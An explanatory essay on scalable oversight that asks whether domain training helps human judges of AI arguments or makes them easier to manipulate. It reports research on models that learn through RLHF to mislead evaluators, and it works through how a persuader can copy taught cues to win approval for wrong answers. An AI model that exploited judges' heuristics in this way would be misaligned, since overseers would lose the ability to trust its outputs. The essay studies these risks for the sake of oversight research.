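# Does domain training make human overseers better judges or easier to manipulate?

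## What is the question, and why does it matter for AI oversight?

In human oversight of AI, people judge what AI systems produce, and developers use those judgements to train, approve or correct the systems. Many overseers have to judge arguments on subjects they hardly know. An obvious remedy is domain training, which means teaching them facts, methods or rules of thumb from the subject. It is unclear whether this improves their judgement, because they may face a persuader, meaning a person or AI system that argues for an answer whether or not it is true.

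In an invented example, a bookkeeper with no medical background has to decide whether a trial shows that a new tablet prevents migraine. One AI system argues that it does, because 300 patients took the tablet for three months and their attacks fell from eight a month to five. A second AI system argues that it does not, because the trial had no control group (similar patients who went without the tablet). People tend to join migraine trials when their attacks are at their worst, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. The drop impresses the bookkeeper, and she sides with the first system, about 60% sure. She then takes a one-day course in reading clinical trials and learns to distrust studies without a control group. When she rereads the two arguments, this time she correctly sides with the second system, and is 90% sure.

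The bookkeeper's next question concerns an infection that has killed every known untreated patient within a month. Doctors gave a new drug to twenty patients, and fifteen were alive a year later. One system argues that the drug works, and the other objects that the study had no control group. The objection is weak because doctors know what happens without treatment. Before the course, she would probably have accepted the fifteen survivals as evidence that the drug works. Now she may well reject the sound argument and again be 90% sure of her answer.

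### How a judgement becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a mistake like the bookkeeper's carries over into the model's training. People compare candidate responses to a prompt and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses that earn a high predicted reward. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preferences can reflect a response's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with the annotator's own views, and that training then favours those features too. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares this to a layperson who hires a physicist and pays by how good the answers look, which creates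 an incentive for the physicist to give lazy and incorrect answers.

A judge's systematic errors do more damage in training than random ones. If a judge picks the wrong answer one time in five at random, correct answers still win 80% of comparisons, and telling the truth remains the best way to earn reward. If the judge errs equally often but always on the same kind of case, such as when a wrong answer comes with impressive statistics, those wrong answers win every time, and training on the verdicts will push a system towards producing more of them. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system learns through training to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that when AI agents do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

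Experimental evidence supports blaming the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on an oracle reward, which rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Under the oracle reward, correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong work also rose far less than under the imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, the explanations given with the answers were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure.

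Human judges no longer supply all the feedback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift towards feedback from other AI systems. But automated judges often still depend on people. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), for instance, presents a method in which a panel of domain experts calibrates AI judges that then run on their own. An error shared by the panel could therefore reappear in a very large number of verdicts. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

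### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. In an example from *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The methods generally aim to reduce a problem that is too hard for the judge to one the judge can handle.

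Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, is one such method. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, so each has a reason to expose the flaws in its opponent's case. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the fullest early discussion of the judge's role and illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can follow both. The hope is that when both sides play as well as possible, the argument most convincing to a human is the one for the true and useful answer.

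Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert (the consultant), human or AI, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. Experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. As in ordinary RLHF, nobody is responsible for pointing out what the expert left out. In the human version, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

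A recent comparison suggests that debate helps lay judges but still leaves them wrong much of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief on the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong model raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Still, a developer who trained on the verdicts after debate would have rewarded the false side in more than two cases out of five. Domain training might reduce that remaining error.

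### Irving and Askell on judges

Irving and Askell wrote their paper to recruit social scientists, arguing that whether debate works depends on facts about people that machine-learning research cannot supply. They first consider how well people judge by default. Someone picked at random might fall for a convincing fallacy, and AI debaters would then learn to use it. Once the judge is fixed, training selects debaters that either help that judge or exploit their weaknesses.

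Irving and Askell could report little from their own trials, and the results were mixed. In one informal debate on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar as the honest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge asked questions along the way, and every judge identified the honest side. Irving and Askell did not offer these transcripts as data. Later, at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found more discouraging evidence about relying on judges' raw ability. Free-form debates did not work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

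A filter for selecting good judges could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or known experts. Ideally the filter would need no independent source of truth, because debate is for questions where no such source exists. Irving and Askell warn that good filters may not exist, and that any filter might introduce its own bias.

They add that subject experts seem the natural choice, but that knowing a field well and judging debates about it well may be separate skills. They cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also evidence that "expert" political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. More recently, the recruiters behind *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* have drawn the same distinction. They treat domain knowledge as "necessary but not sufficient" and look for people whose work involves having their conclusions challenged.

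A related question is whether skill at judging transfers between subjects. Expertise often does not transfer, but Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might. If judging skill does not transfer, nobody can have much confidence in a judge's verdicts on the new questions that more capable systems will raise.

The paper lists ways people might learn to judge better (peer review, practice, debiasing, argument mapping, expert panels and tournaments) without ranking them. Its optimism is based partly on an analogy with forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept doing so for years. Their skill could be traced to particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice. Brief training also helped forecasters in general. Irving and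 Askell hoped that researchers could likewise find, train or assemble "superjudges".

The analogy to forecasting is encouraging but has two weaknesses. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, whereas the debates that matter most have no known answer. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. The second weakness seems harder to overcome, because a debater rewarded for winning may change its arguments to fool a judge who has adopted a new method, while world events do not adapt to forecasters in this way.

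### The threshold conjecture

The same paper contains a conjecture that debate would work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. An honest debater can improve a judge who has a bias but drops it when someone points it out, or one who can check facts but does not know where to look. A judge with strong confirmation bias accepts misleading evidence that fits an existing belief and dismisses the correction, so a debater wins by appealing to the bias. Debate would therefore amplify the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses.

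Majority voting has a similar threshold. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, it is right only 35.2% of the time. The threshold is exactly 50% for voting on two options, but nobody has located it for debate.

Irving and Askell called their threshold model "only intuition" and named two ways it could fail. The region between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold. The idea still appears in later work, such as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

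The results from Carro and colleagues don't fit a single threshold well. After reading debates, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% accuracy, as expected of a weak judge. But the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Human judges became more accurate, even though the researchers presume they were furthest below the debaters in ability. The threshold may vary by question, or judges may differ in ways that a single scale of ability cannot capture. If it varies by question, a short course might put the bookkeeper above the threshold for migraine tablets but leave her below it for fatal infections, without her noticing the difference.

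### Four things called training

"Training" can mean several things here, and a day's course in reading trials could contain all of them.

- Subject knowledge consists of facts and methods: what a control group is for, or why migraine attacks come and go.
- A domain heuristic is a rule of thumb for telling good from bad work in the subject, such as "distrust a study without a control group". A judge can apply it without knowing why it usually holds, or when it does not.
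- Practice with feedback means judging many arguments and learning after each one which side was right.
- Warnings about manipulation concern the persuader more than the subject: beware of jargon, of sheer length, of a confident tone.

Domain training in the strict sense consists of subject knowledge and heuristics. A course may also include practice, which can use material from the subject or from elsewhere, and general warnings, such as one about jargon, which applies equally to tax law and medicine. If judges do better after a course that mixes these, we can't tell from that result alone which part helped, or whether one part did harm that the others offset.

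Irving and Askell treat the choice of judges as an engineering problem, in which developers can train people or drop those who do badly. They could not rule out a need for tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. If all those people took the same course, they might also acquire the same blind spots, and adding more judges would not average those out.

### Two hypotheses

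The hopeful hypothesis is that domain training improves discernment, the ability to accept sound arguments and reject unsound ones, and that the improvement lasts after persuaders adapt to it. Irving and Askell warn that an experiment with debaters picked at random might find honest debaters winning only because nobody had yet learned to lie well. The hypothesis is false if trained judges separate sound from unsound arguments no better than untrained ones, if they merely become more suspicious of everything, or if their advantage disappears against a persuader that has adapted to what they learned.

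The hypothesis that domain training makes overseers easier to manipulate contains two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that training gives a persuader more to exploit. This is false if adapted persuaders win with wrong answers no more often against trained judges than against untrained ones. The second is that training raises judges' confidence more than their accuracy and so damages calibration, the match between how sure judges are and how often they are right.

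Both hypotheses would be wrong if a course changed nothing. Both could also be partly right, since a course might make judges more accurate on most arguments but less accurate on one narrow kind. That would count as a success in a classroom, but it might not in AI training, because a system rewarded for winning would tend to use that narrow kind of argument.

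## How can better judgement be told apart from more suspicion?

Suppose that after her course the bookkeeper rejects the case for both drugs. She is right about the migraine tablet but wrong about the infection drug. She may have learned to tell good trials from bad ones and slipped once, or she may simply have become harder to convince. Two verdicts are too few to tell which. With more, researchers can separate the two changes using signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as how well people pick out a faint tone.

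### Hits, false alarms and the acceptance threshold

In the simplest version, a judge reads one argument at a time and accepts or rejects it. The judge's hit rate is the share of sound arguments they accept, and their false-alarm rate is the share of misleading arguments they accept.

The theory assumes that the judge finds each argument convincing to some degree. Sound arguments are more convincing on average than misleading ones, but the two groups overlap because people sometimes argue badly for the truth or well for a falsehood. The judge accepts any argument whose convincingness exceeds an acceptance threshold. The judge can therefore accept fewer misleading arguments (false alarms) either by getting better at telling them from sound ones or by raising the threshold.

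Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a formula for each quantity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Discernment, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the average sound argument and the average misleading one, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the distance of the judge's cutoff from the neutral point midway between those averages. It is positive if the judge is suspicious and negative if the judge is credulous. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(20%) is −0.842.

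Suppose an untrained judge reads 100 sound and 100 misleading arguments, and accepts 80 of the sound ones and 40 of the misleading ones. Accepting 40% of the misleading arguments puts the judge's threshold for acceptance 0.253 standard deviations above their average. Accepting 80% of the sound ones puts the same threshold 0.842 standard deviations below theirs. The two averages are therefore 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10, standard deviations apart. The table compares this judge with one whom a course has made more suspicious and one whom a course has made more discerning.

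| Judge | Sound arguments accepted | Misleading arguments accepted | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| More suspicious | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| More discerning | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

The suspicious and discerning judges each accept 20 fewer unsound arguments than the untrained judge. The suspicious judge also rejects 20 more sound arguments than the untrained judge, while the discerning judge rejects no more.

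Percent correct agrees with d′ here only because the numbers are symmetrical. If 90 of every 100 arguments were misleading, the suspicious judge would be right 78% of the time and the untrained judge 62%, though they are equally discerning. If 90 of every 100 were sound, the two figures would swap. Even if half the arguments were sound and half misleading, a very strict judge who accepted 30% of the sound ones and about 5% of the misleading ones would be right 62% of the time, with the same d′ of 1.10.

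Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found such a case among AI overseers. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's criteria. Some recommendations came with an account of how they had been checked, and the researchers varied how detailed it was. When the customer reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed one. The overseers still caught nearly every bad recommendation, but they rejected 60% of the good ones, up from 39%. Their d′ did not fall (2.42 with no account, 2.68 with the most detailed one). Judged by accuracy alone, they would have seemed less able, when they had in fact become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual accuracy and reliance scores can also hide a shift in threshold in research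 on people who take AI advice.

Extra suspicion can be worth having if accepting a bad argument does much more harm than rejecting a good one. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, it was worth having only if a missed error did about fifteen times as much harm as a false rejection. Suspicion can also backfire, since the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies that users do better to accept more advice from an AI system that is more accurate than they are. A developer who wants stricter judges may not need a training course, because an instruction can move the threshold for accepting an argument, as definitions of reasonable doubt move jurors' threshold for convicting.

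In debate, the judge instead chooses between two arguments. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this choice involves no threshold, because the judge takes whichever argument seems stronger. Percent correct is then a fair measure of discernment, so long as the judge favours neither side in advance. By their formula, a judge with a d′ of 1.10 would pick the sound argument from a pair about 78% of the time. A general suspicion of arguments would not affect the choice, because it would apply equally to both sides. But the bookkeeper has learned to side with whoever calls the evidence too weak, and in a set of debates where that side was usually right, her habit would look like discernment. Experimenters can guard against this by making the sceptical side right exactly half the time.

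The formula for d′ also assumes that convincingness is normally distributed for both kinds of argument, with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the threshold. It is worth asking judges to rate how sure they are, because these ratings can reveal a difference in spread that accept-or-reject verdicts alone can't.

### Testing on misleading arguments alone

Researchers who gave the three judges only misleading arguments would record false-alarm rates of 40%, 20% and 20%, so they would rate the suspicious and the discerning judge the same and both courses as equally successful. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) object to this design, which is common in research on false news, in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. A treatment can look effective on false items while doing more harm than good, because true news is far more common and people who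 distrust everything will mostly be distrusting true reports. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) report evidence of this danger in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*.

Guay and colleagues recommend testing people on both true and false items and subtracting the average rating of the false items from that of the true ones. Researchers should then look at the two averages separately to see which one changed. For the three judges in the table, the differences are 40, 40 and 60 points, which ranks them correctly. However, the difference still depends partly on the judge's threshold. The very strict judge would score only 25 points despite having the same d′ as the untrained one, so it is safer to publish the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as well.

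Researchers also need to choose the mix of true and false items carefully. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, warns that a rise in scepticism may be an artefact of showing participants too many false items. Participants who see mostly falsehoods could reasonably start to expect them.

### Calibration

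A judge's confidence can also change while their accuracy stays the same. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) defines perfect calibration by the example of people who are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% confident across a set of judgements. In the invented figures below, a judge gives 200 verdicts before a course and 200 after it.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts before | Correct before | Verdicts after | Correct after |
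|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| 90% | 0 | – | 100 | 78 (78%) |
| Average or total | 70% confident | 140 (70%) | 81% confident | 140 (70%) |

The judge is right as often as before but is now eleven points too confident. A course could easily have this effect. The bookkeeper now recognises the vocabulary of clinical trials and can give a reason for each verdict, which feels like knowing the answer even when the reason doesn't apply to the case. Help from AI may have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment in which people with AI assistance performed roughly three points better but overestimated their performance by about four.

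Overconfidence would matter more if developers weighted judges' verdicts by their stated confidence, and AISI asks whether doing so would improve training. For the judge in the table, the 100 verdicts made at 90% confidence would get the most weight, but 22 of them are wrong, compared with the ten expected at that confidence.

A useful judge is also less confident when wrong than when right, which average confidence alone doesn't show. One of the AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Next-80B, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good recommendations and 94.9 when it correctly accepted them, so its confidence was almost no help in spotting errors. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 75.6 and 91.3. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing human debate judges for this too, using meta-d′, which measures how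 well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones in the same units as d′.

Researchers also have to give judges a reason to report their confidence honestly. In the programming task of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75% and $2 for saying they were unsure. A wrong verdict still earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence. An evaluator who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 from claiming full confidence but only $3.20 from saying 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as true probabilities. An experiment on calibration would need a rule that pays judges most for honest reports, such as a deduction that grows with the square of the gap between stated confidence and the outcome.

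### The experiment the question needs

AISI lists how to design human experiments on scalable oversight among its open problems. A convincing experiment on domain training would have to vary both the judges and the persuaders.

Researchers would recruit people who do not know the subject and randomly assign half of them to domain training. The other half would take an equally long course on something unrelated, because taking any course might make people more careful or more sure of themselves. The analysis should keep everyone in their original group, including those who don't finish their course. People who finish a demanding course may have been better judges all along, so leaving out the rest could make the training look more effective than it is.

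Both groups would then judge the same questions, with equal numbers of sound and misleading arguments. Some of the sound ones should break the rules of thumb that the course teaches, as the infection study does by having no control group. Without such cases, a judge who applied the rules blindly would get every answer right.

The fixed version of the persuader writes its arguments without any information about the judges. The adapted version first practises on a separate pool of people who have taken the course and adjusts to whichever arguments win, before facing new judges on new questions. Another copy of the persuader should practise for just as long on untrained judges, because practice alone makes a persuader more dangerous. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training a model on a reward that imitated human evaluations raised the share of wrong answers that people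 approved from 41.0% to 65.1%, even though none of those people had taken a course in between.

Suppose untrained judges accept 40% of a fixed persuader's misleading arguments and trained judges accept 20%. Then suppose one persuader practises on untrained judges and another on trained judges. If each group's acceptance rate rose to 60% for untrained judges and 35% for trained ones, the training would still help. If the rates rose to 60% and 70%, the training would have made people easier to manipulate, despite its success in the test with fixed arguments. To find out why, researchers could test the persuader that practised on trained judges against untrained ones. If it did well only against trained judges, it would probably be exploiting something in the course. If it did equally well against both groups, it would more likely have found a general human weakness.

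Practising on people is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues used six language models as stand-ins for people when preparing slanted debates, and kept a debate only if at least one model shifted towards the slanted side and none shifted away. This is a cheap form of adaptation, but it is uncertain how closely a language model resembles a person who has just spent a day learning about clinical trials.

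### How many judges it would take

Suppose each judge gives one verdict, and the researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where none exists and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The standard approximation for comparing two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 judges per group,

or about 580 people in all. Asking whether the benefit of training shrinks by ten points once persuaders adapt is harder, because it means comparing one difference with another. That takes about 580 judges in each of four groups, more than 2,300 people.

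Liu and colleagues, for example, tested four persuasive tactics on 369 judges who gave one verdict each, which left about 80 judges for each tactic. The estimated effects ranged from 7 to 11 percentage points, all in the expected direction, but no single tactic's effect was statistically significant. For arguments containing fallacies, the data were compatible with anything from a four-point effect in the opposite direction to an eighteen-point effect in the expected one.

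Each judge can give several verdicts, but one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, ten verdicts from one judge give about as much information as five verdicts from five different judges, and the simple comparison needs around 55 judges per group.

The number of questions also limits how precisely a study can measure the effect of training. If that effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with 16 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way, however many people take part. Detecting an average effect of ten points would take more than 30 questions. Chen and colleagues therefore treated their 19 tasks, not their 4,551 judgements, as the unit of analysis. Guay and colleagues likewise advise allowing for variation among both participants and items.

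### Why experts and novices are not enough

Comparing existing experts with non-experts would be much cheaper, but the two groups may have differed before any training. People choose medicine, and medical schools select among them, partly for the kind of reasoning that judging an argument requires. If doctors judge drug trials better than bookkeepers do, they might have done so before medical school. Statistical adjustment can help only with the differences that researchers measured.

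Experts and novices in published studies have often done different tasks, too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the people checking programs were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Most of the people checking answers about a long text described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. After RLHF, false approvals rose by 18 percentage points among the programmers and 24 among the readers. The programmers' expertise might explain the smaller rise, but they also had ten minutes per item instead of three and could run the code.

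Expertise is also often self-reported. Liu and colleagues asked participants about their debating experience and their familiarity with detective puzzles, the subject of the debates they would judge. People who overrate their familiarity may also overrate the accuracy of their verdicts. Self-described experts could then appear overconfident even if real knowledge had no effect on confidence.

Unlike a randomised course, these comparisons can cover ten years of experience in medicine, which nobody can assign at random. If doctors with that much experience still fell for arguments adapted to them, it would be hard to expect a bookkeeper to do better after a one-day course.

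## Why might a taught rule of thumb help a persuader?

A taught rule of thumb usually relies on a cue, a feature that sound arguments tend to have and misleading ones tend to lack. The bookkeeper's cue is a control group. It helps her only as long as misleading arguments seldom include one, and a persuader who gains by winning has a reason to add one to a misleading argument.

### When the cue spreads

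Suppose a cue appears in 80% of sound arguments and 20% of misleading ones, and a course teaches judges to accept arguments with the cue and reject those without it. If half the arguments are sound, these judges are right 80% of the time.

A persuader then adds the cue to a share f of the misleading arguments that lack it. Of every 100 misleading arguments, 80 lacked the cue, so judges now correctly reject only 80 × (1 − f) of them. They still accept 80 of every 100 sound ones. Their accuracy is therefore

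½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8 × (1 − f) = 0.8 − 0.4f.

Untrained judges who ignore the cue are right 60% of the time, whatever the persuader does. Once f exceeds one half, they do better than the trained judges.

| Share of cue-less misleading arguments given the cue (f) | Misleading arguments accepted | Correct verdicts | Accepted arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 80% |
| ¼ | 40 of 100 | 70% | 67% |
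| ½ | 60 of 100 | 60% | 57% |
| ¾ | 80 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100 of 100 | 40% | 44% |

In the last row of the table, trained judges do worse than chance because they accept every misleading argument and reject the one-fifth of sound arguments that lack the cue. Honest persuaders can also add the cue, but they gain much less from it. Most sound arguments already have it, so adding it to the rest would raise accuracy by only ten points.

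A judge who learned that the cue is right 80% of the time will probably still feel 80% sure of each argument she accepts. But when f is one half, only 57% of those arguments are sound (last column). A persuader who copies a single cue can therefore win more approvals for wrong answers and also make judges overconfident.

How much the rule helps a persuader depends on whether it replaces the judge's own sense of an argument or adds to it. Suppose she accepts an argument only if it has the cue and also convinces her by her old standards, which pass 60% of sound arguments and 40% of misleading ones regardless of the cue. Her accuracy starts at 70%, compared with 80% using the rule alone, but it falls only to 54% when every misleading argument has the cue. She is more accurate than the untrained judges until about 63% of misleading arguments have the cue.

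Judges might also notice that the cue has stopped working and drop it. But they would first have to find out which of the arguments they accepted were misleading, and overseers often never find out.

### Cues that cost something to copy

Cues spread further when they are easier to copy. A language model can use technical vocabulary with no effort and add citations with very little. A judge who reruns a calculation is much harder to satisfy. An argument that depends on a wrong sum can pass this check only if the persuader corrects the sum, and then it no longer supports the wrong answer. However, the check takes time and covers only the arithmetic, so the figures used in the sum may still be wrong.

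The bookkeeper's rule lies somewhere between these. Running a proper control group is much harder than mentioning one, but a poor one may satisfy the rule just as well. For example, a trial could compare patients who took the migraine tablet with patients who declined it, even though the two groups might differ in many other ways. A one-day course can easily teach someone to look for a control group, but teaching her to tell whether the groups were comparable takes longer.

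Computer scientists have studied the same problem in software that sorts people. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children's success at school is highly correlated with the number of books in their parents' home. If a school used that number to choose its pupils, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

They model the situation as a game between two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may change his features before the Jury applies it, but changing them lowers his payoff. The Jury wants its decisions to fit his original features. Acceptance is worth two units more than rejection, so he makes the change that gets him accepted with the smallest loss, if that loss is less than two units.

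If gaming the rule is like buying books, the Jury can compensate by raising the bar. Suppose 100 books mark out a suitable pupil, and parents would buy at most 50 more to win a place. The school should then ask for 150, which only families who started with at least 100 will reach, though suitable families will have to buy books too. If books were free, no bar would be high enough, and a judge who relies on vocabulary has roughly that problem.

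Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs follow no such simple pattern, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar result for the more modest aim of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words and capital letters but would be reluctant to remove web links and phone numbers, because spam without them may no longer earn its sender anything. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little, and even when these assumptions were partly wrong. But the researchers set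 the assumptions by hand and simulated the spammers' responses, and software applies a rule more consistently than a person would. The idea that seems most likely to carry over to human judges is that a check is robust if a misleading argument can't pass it without defeating its own purpose.

Keeping a course's content secret may not stop a persuader from exploiting the rule it teaches. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable, because a rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions it produces. In RLHF, training on the overseers' verdicts makes a system use a cue more often if that cue wins favorable verdicts, even if the system has no information about the course.

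### What an opponent adds

In debate, the other side can point out that a cue gives no real support. People often make a similar assumption about lobbying and court cases, that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses when this is true. The parties in its model supply verifiable information, so they can withhold a fact but can't invent one.

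They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about both the subject and the parties' aims. Such a person knows what a party could have disclosed and can treat silence as bad news. For a decision-maker without these advantages, competition is not enough in general. It helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision-maker then needs less prior knowledge and strategic skill.

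Two debaters competing for one verdict have directly opposed interests, while a consultant has no opponent. If the theory carries over, domain training should matter more in consultancy than in debate. The theory also suggests using a heuristic to question the consultant rather than to sort arguments by whether they contain the cue. The bookkeeper could use hers to ask why the consultant never mentioned a control group.

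The result depends on the judge being able to verify the information. If one debater says the trial had a proper control group and the other denies it, a judge who can't check has to rely on cues to decide which of them sounds right. Researchers can't work out from the theory how often this happens, but they can measure it in experiments with human judges.

### When better information leaves a judge worse off

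The judges in the cue model follow their rule mechanically, but Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a persuader can gain even from someone who makes no errors of reasoning. In their example, a prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The court judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

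The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The court judge knows how the investigation works, correctly puts each of these defendants' chance of guilt at 50%, and convicts all 60. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everybody without an investigation.

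Giving the decision-maker some independent knowledge doesn't always help them. *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) describes a school that chooses how to grade its students and an employer who sees a student's grade and then interviews the student. Only 20% of the students are suitable. The employer gains one unit from a suitable hire and loses one from an unsuitable hire, so they hire anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be suitable.

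If the interview is right two times in three, the school gets the most students hired by giving a top grade to the 20 suitable students in every 100 and to 10 unsuitable ones. This grade outweighs a bad interview, so the employer hires all 30 and comes out ten units ahead.

If the interview is right three times in four, the school would have to grade more strictly for a passing grade to outweigh a bad interview. It does better to inflate its grades and rely on students who interview well. It passes all 20 suitable students and 60 unsuitable ones. Fifteen from each group interview well, and the employer hires those 30. The school places as many students as before, but the employer's gain falls from ten units to zero.

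In this model, the employer's gain drops once the interview is more than about 71% accurate, and doesn't get back to ten until the interview is 90% accurate. A modest improvement in knowledge can therefore be worse than none, though a large one still helps.

A more accurate interview hurts the employer only because the school changes its grading, so an experiment with a fixed persuader would miss this effect. The damage is limited, because a rational employer never does worse than it would by ignoring the grades. A judge who keeps following a copied cue has no such protection and can do worse than chance.

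Information that both sides can see is safer. *Essays on Strategic Communication* (Kolotilin, 2012) presents an earlier model in which the person deciding benefits from more precise public information. Its example is a drug regulator who makes a company run certain tests, which leaves the company less room to choose tests that suit it. An oversight procedure that required every argument to state whether a trial had a control group might likewise be safer than relying on a judge's private skill.

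These results prove that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. They also assume that the persuader commits in advance to a way of disclosing information and that the decision-maker knows it. An overseer seldom knows how an AI system selects its evidence, so she can't discount that evidence as accurately as the employer discounts inflated grades.

### Where the remaining mistakes collect

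Training a system on reviewers' approval can also weaken a rule of thumb without anyone copying the cue it relies on, because it leaves the system with a larger share of mistakes that reviewers miss. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, continued training could make these mistakes increasingly hard to see.

Suppose half of a system's wrong answers rely on a trial without a control group and the other half have a subtler fault. Untrained judges catch 30% of each kind. Trained judges catch 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, or 60% overall. Trained judges are therefore more likely to approve a wrong answer if it has the subtler fault. If the system eventually produces only wrong answers of that kind, trained judges catch 30%, the same as untrained ones, because the mistakes they learned to catch no longer occur.

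In this example the course is useless but does no harm. Training would leave judges worse off only if it made them worse at spotting the subtler fault. This could happen if they read less carefully once an argument passed the check they had learned. They might also become overconfident, since arguments that pass the check would look better to them than before.

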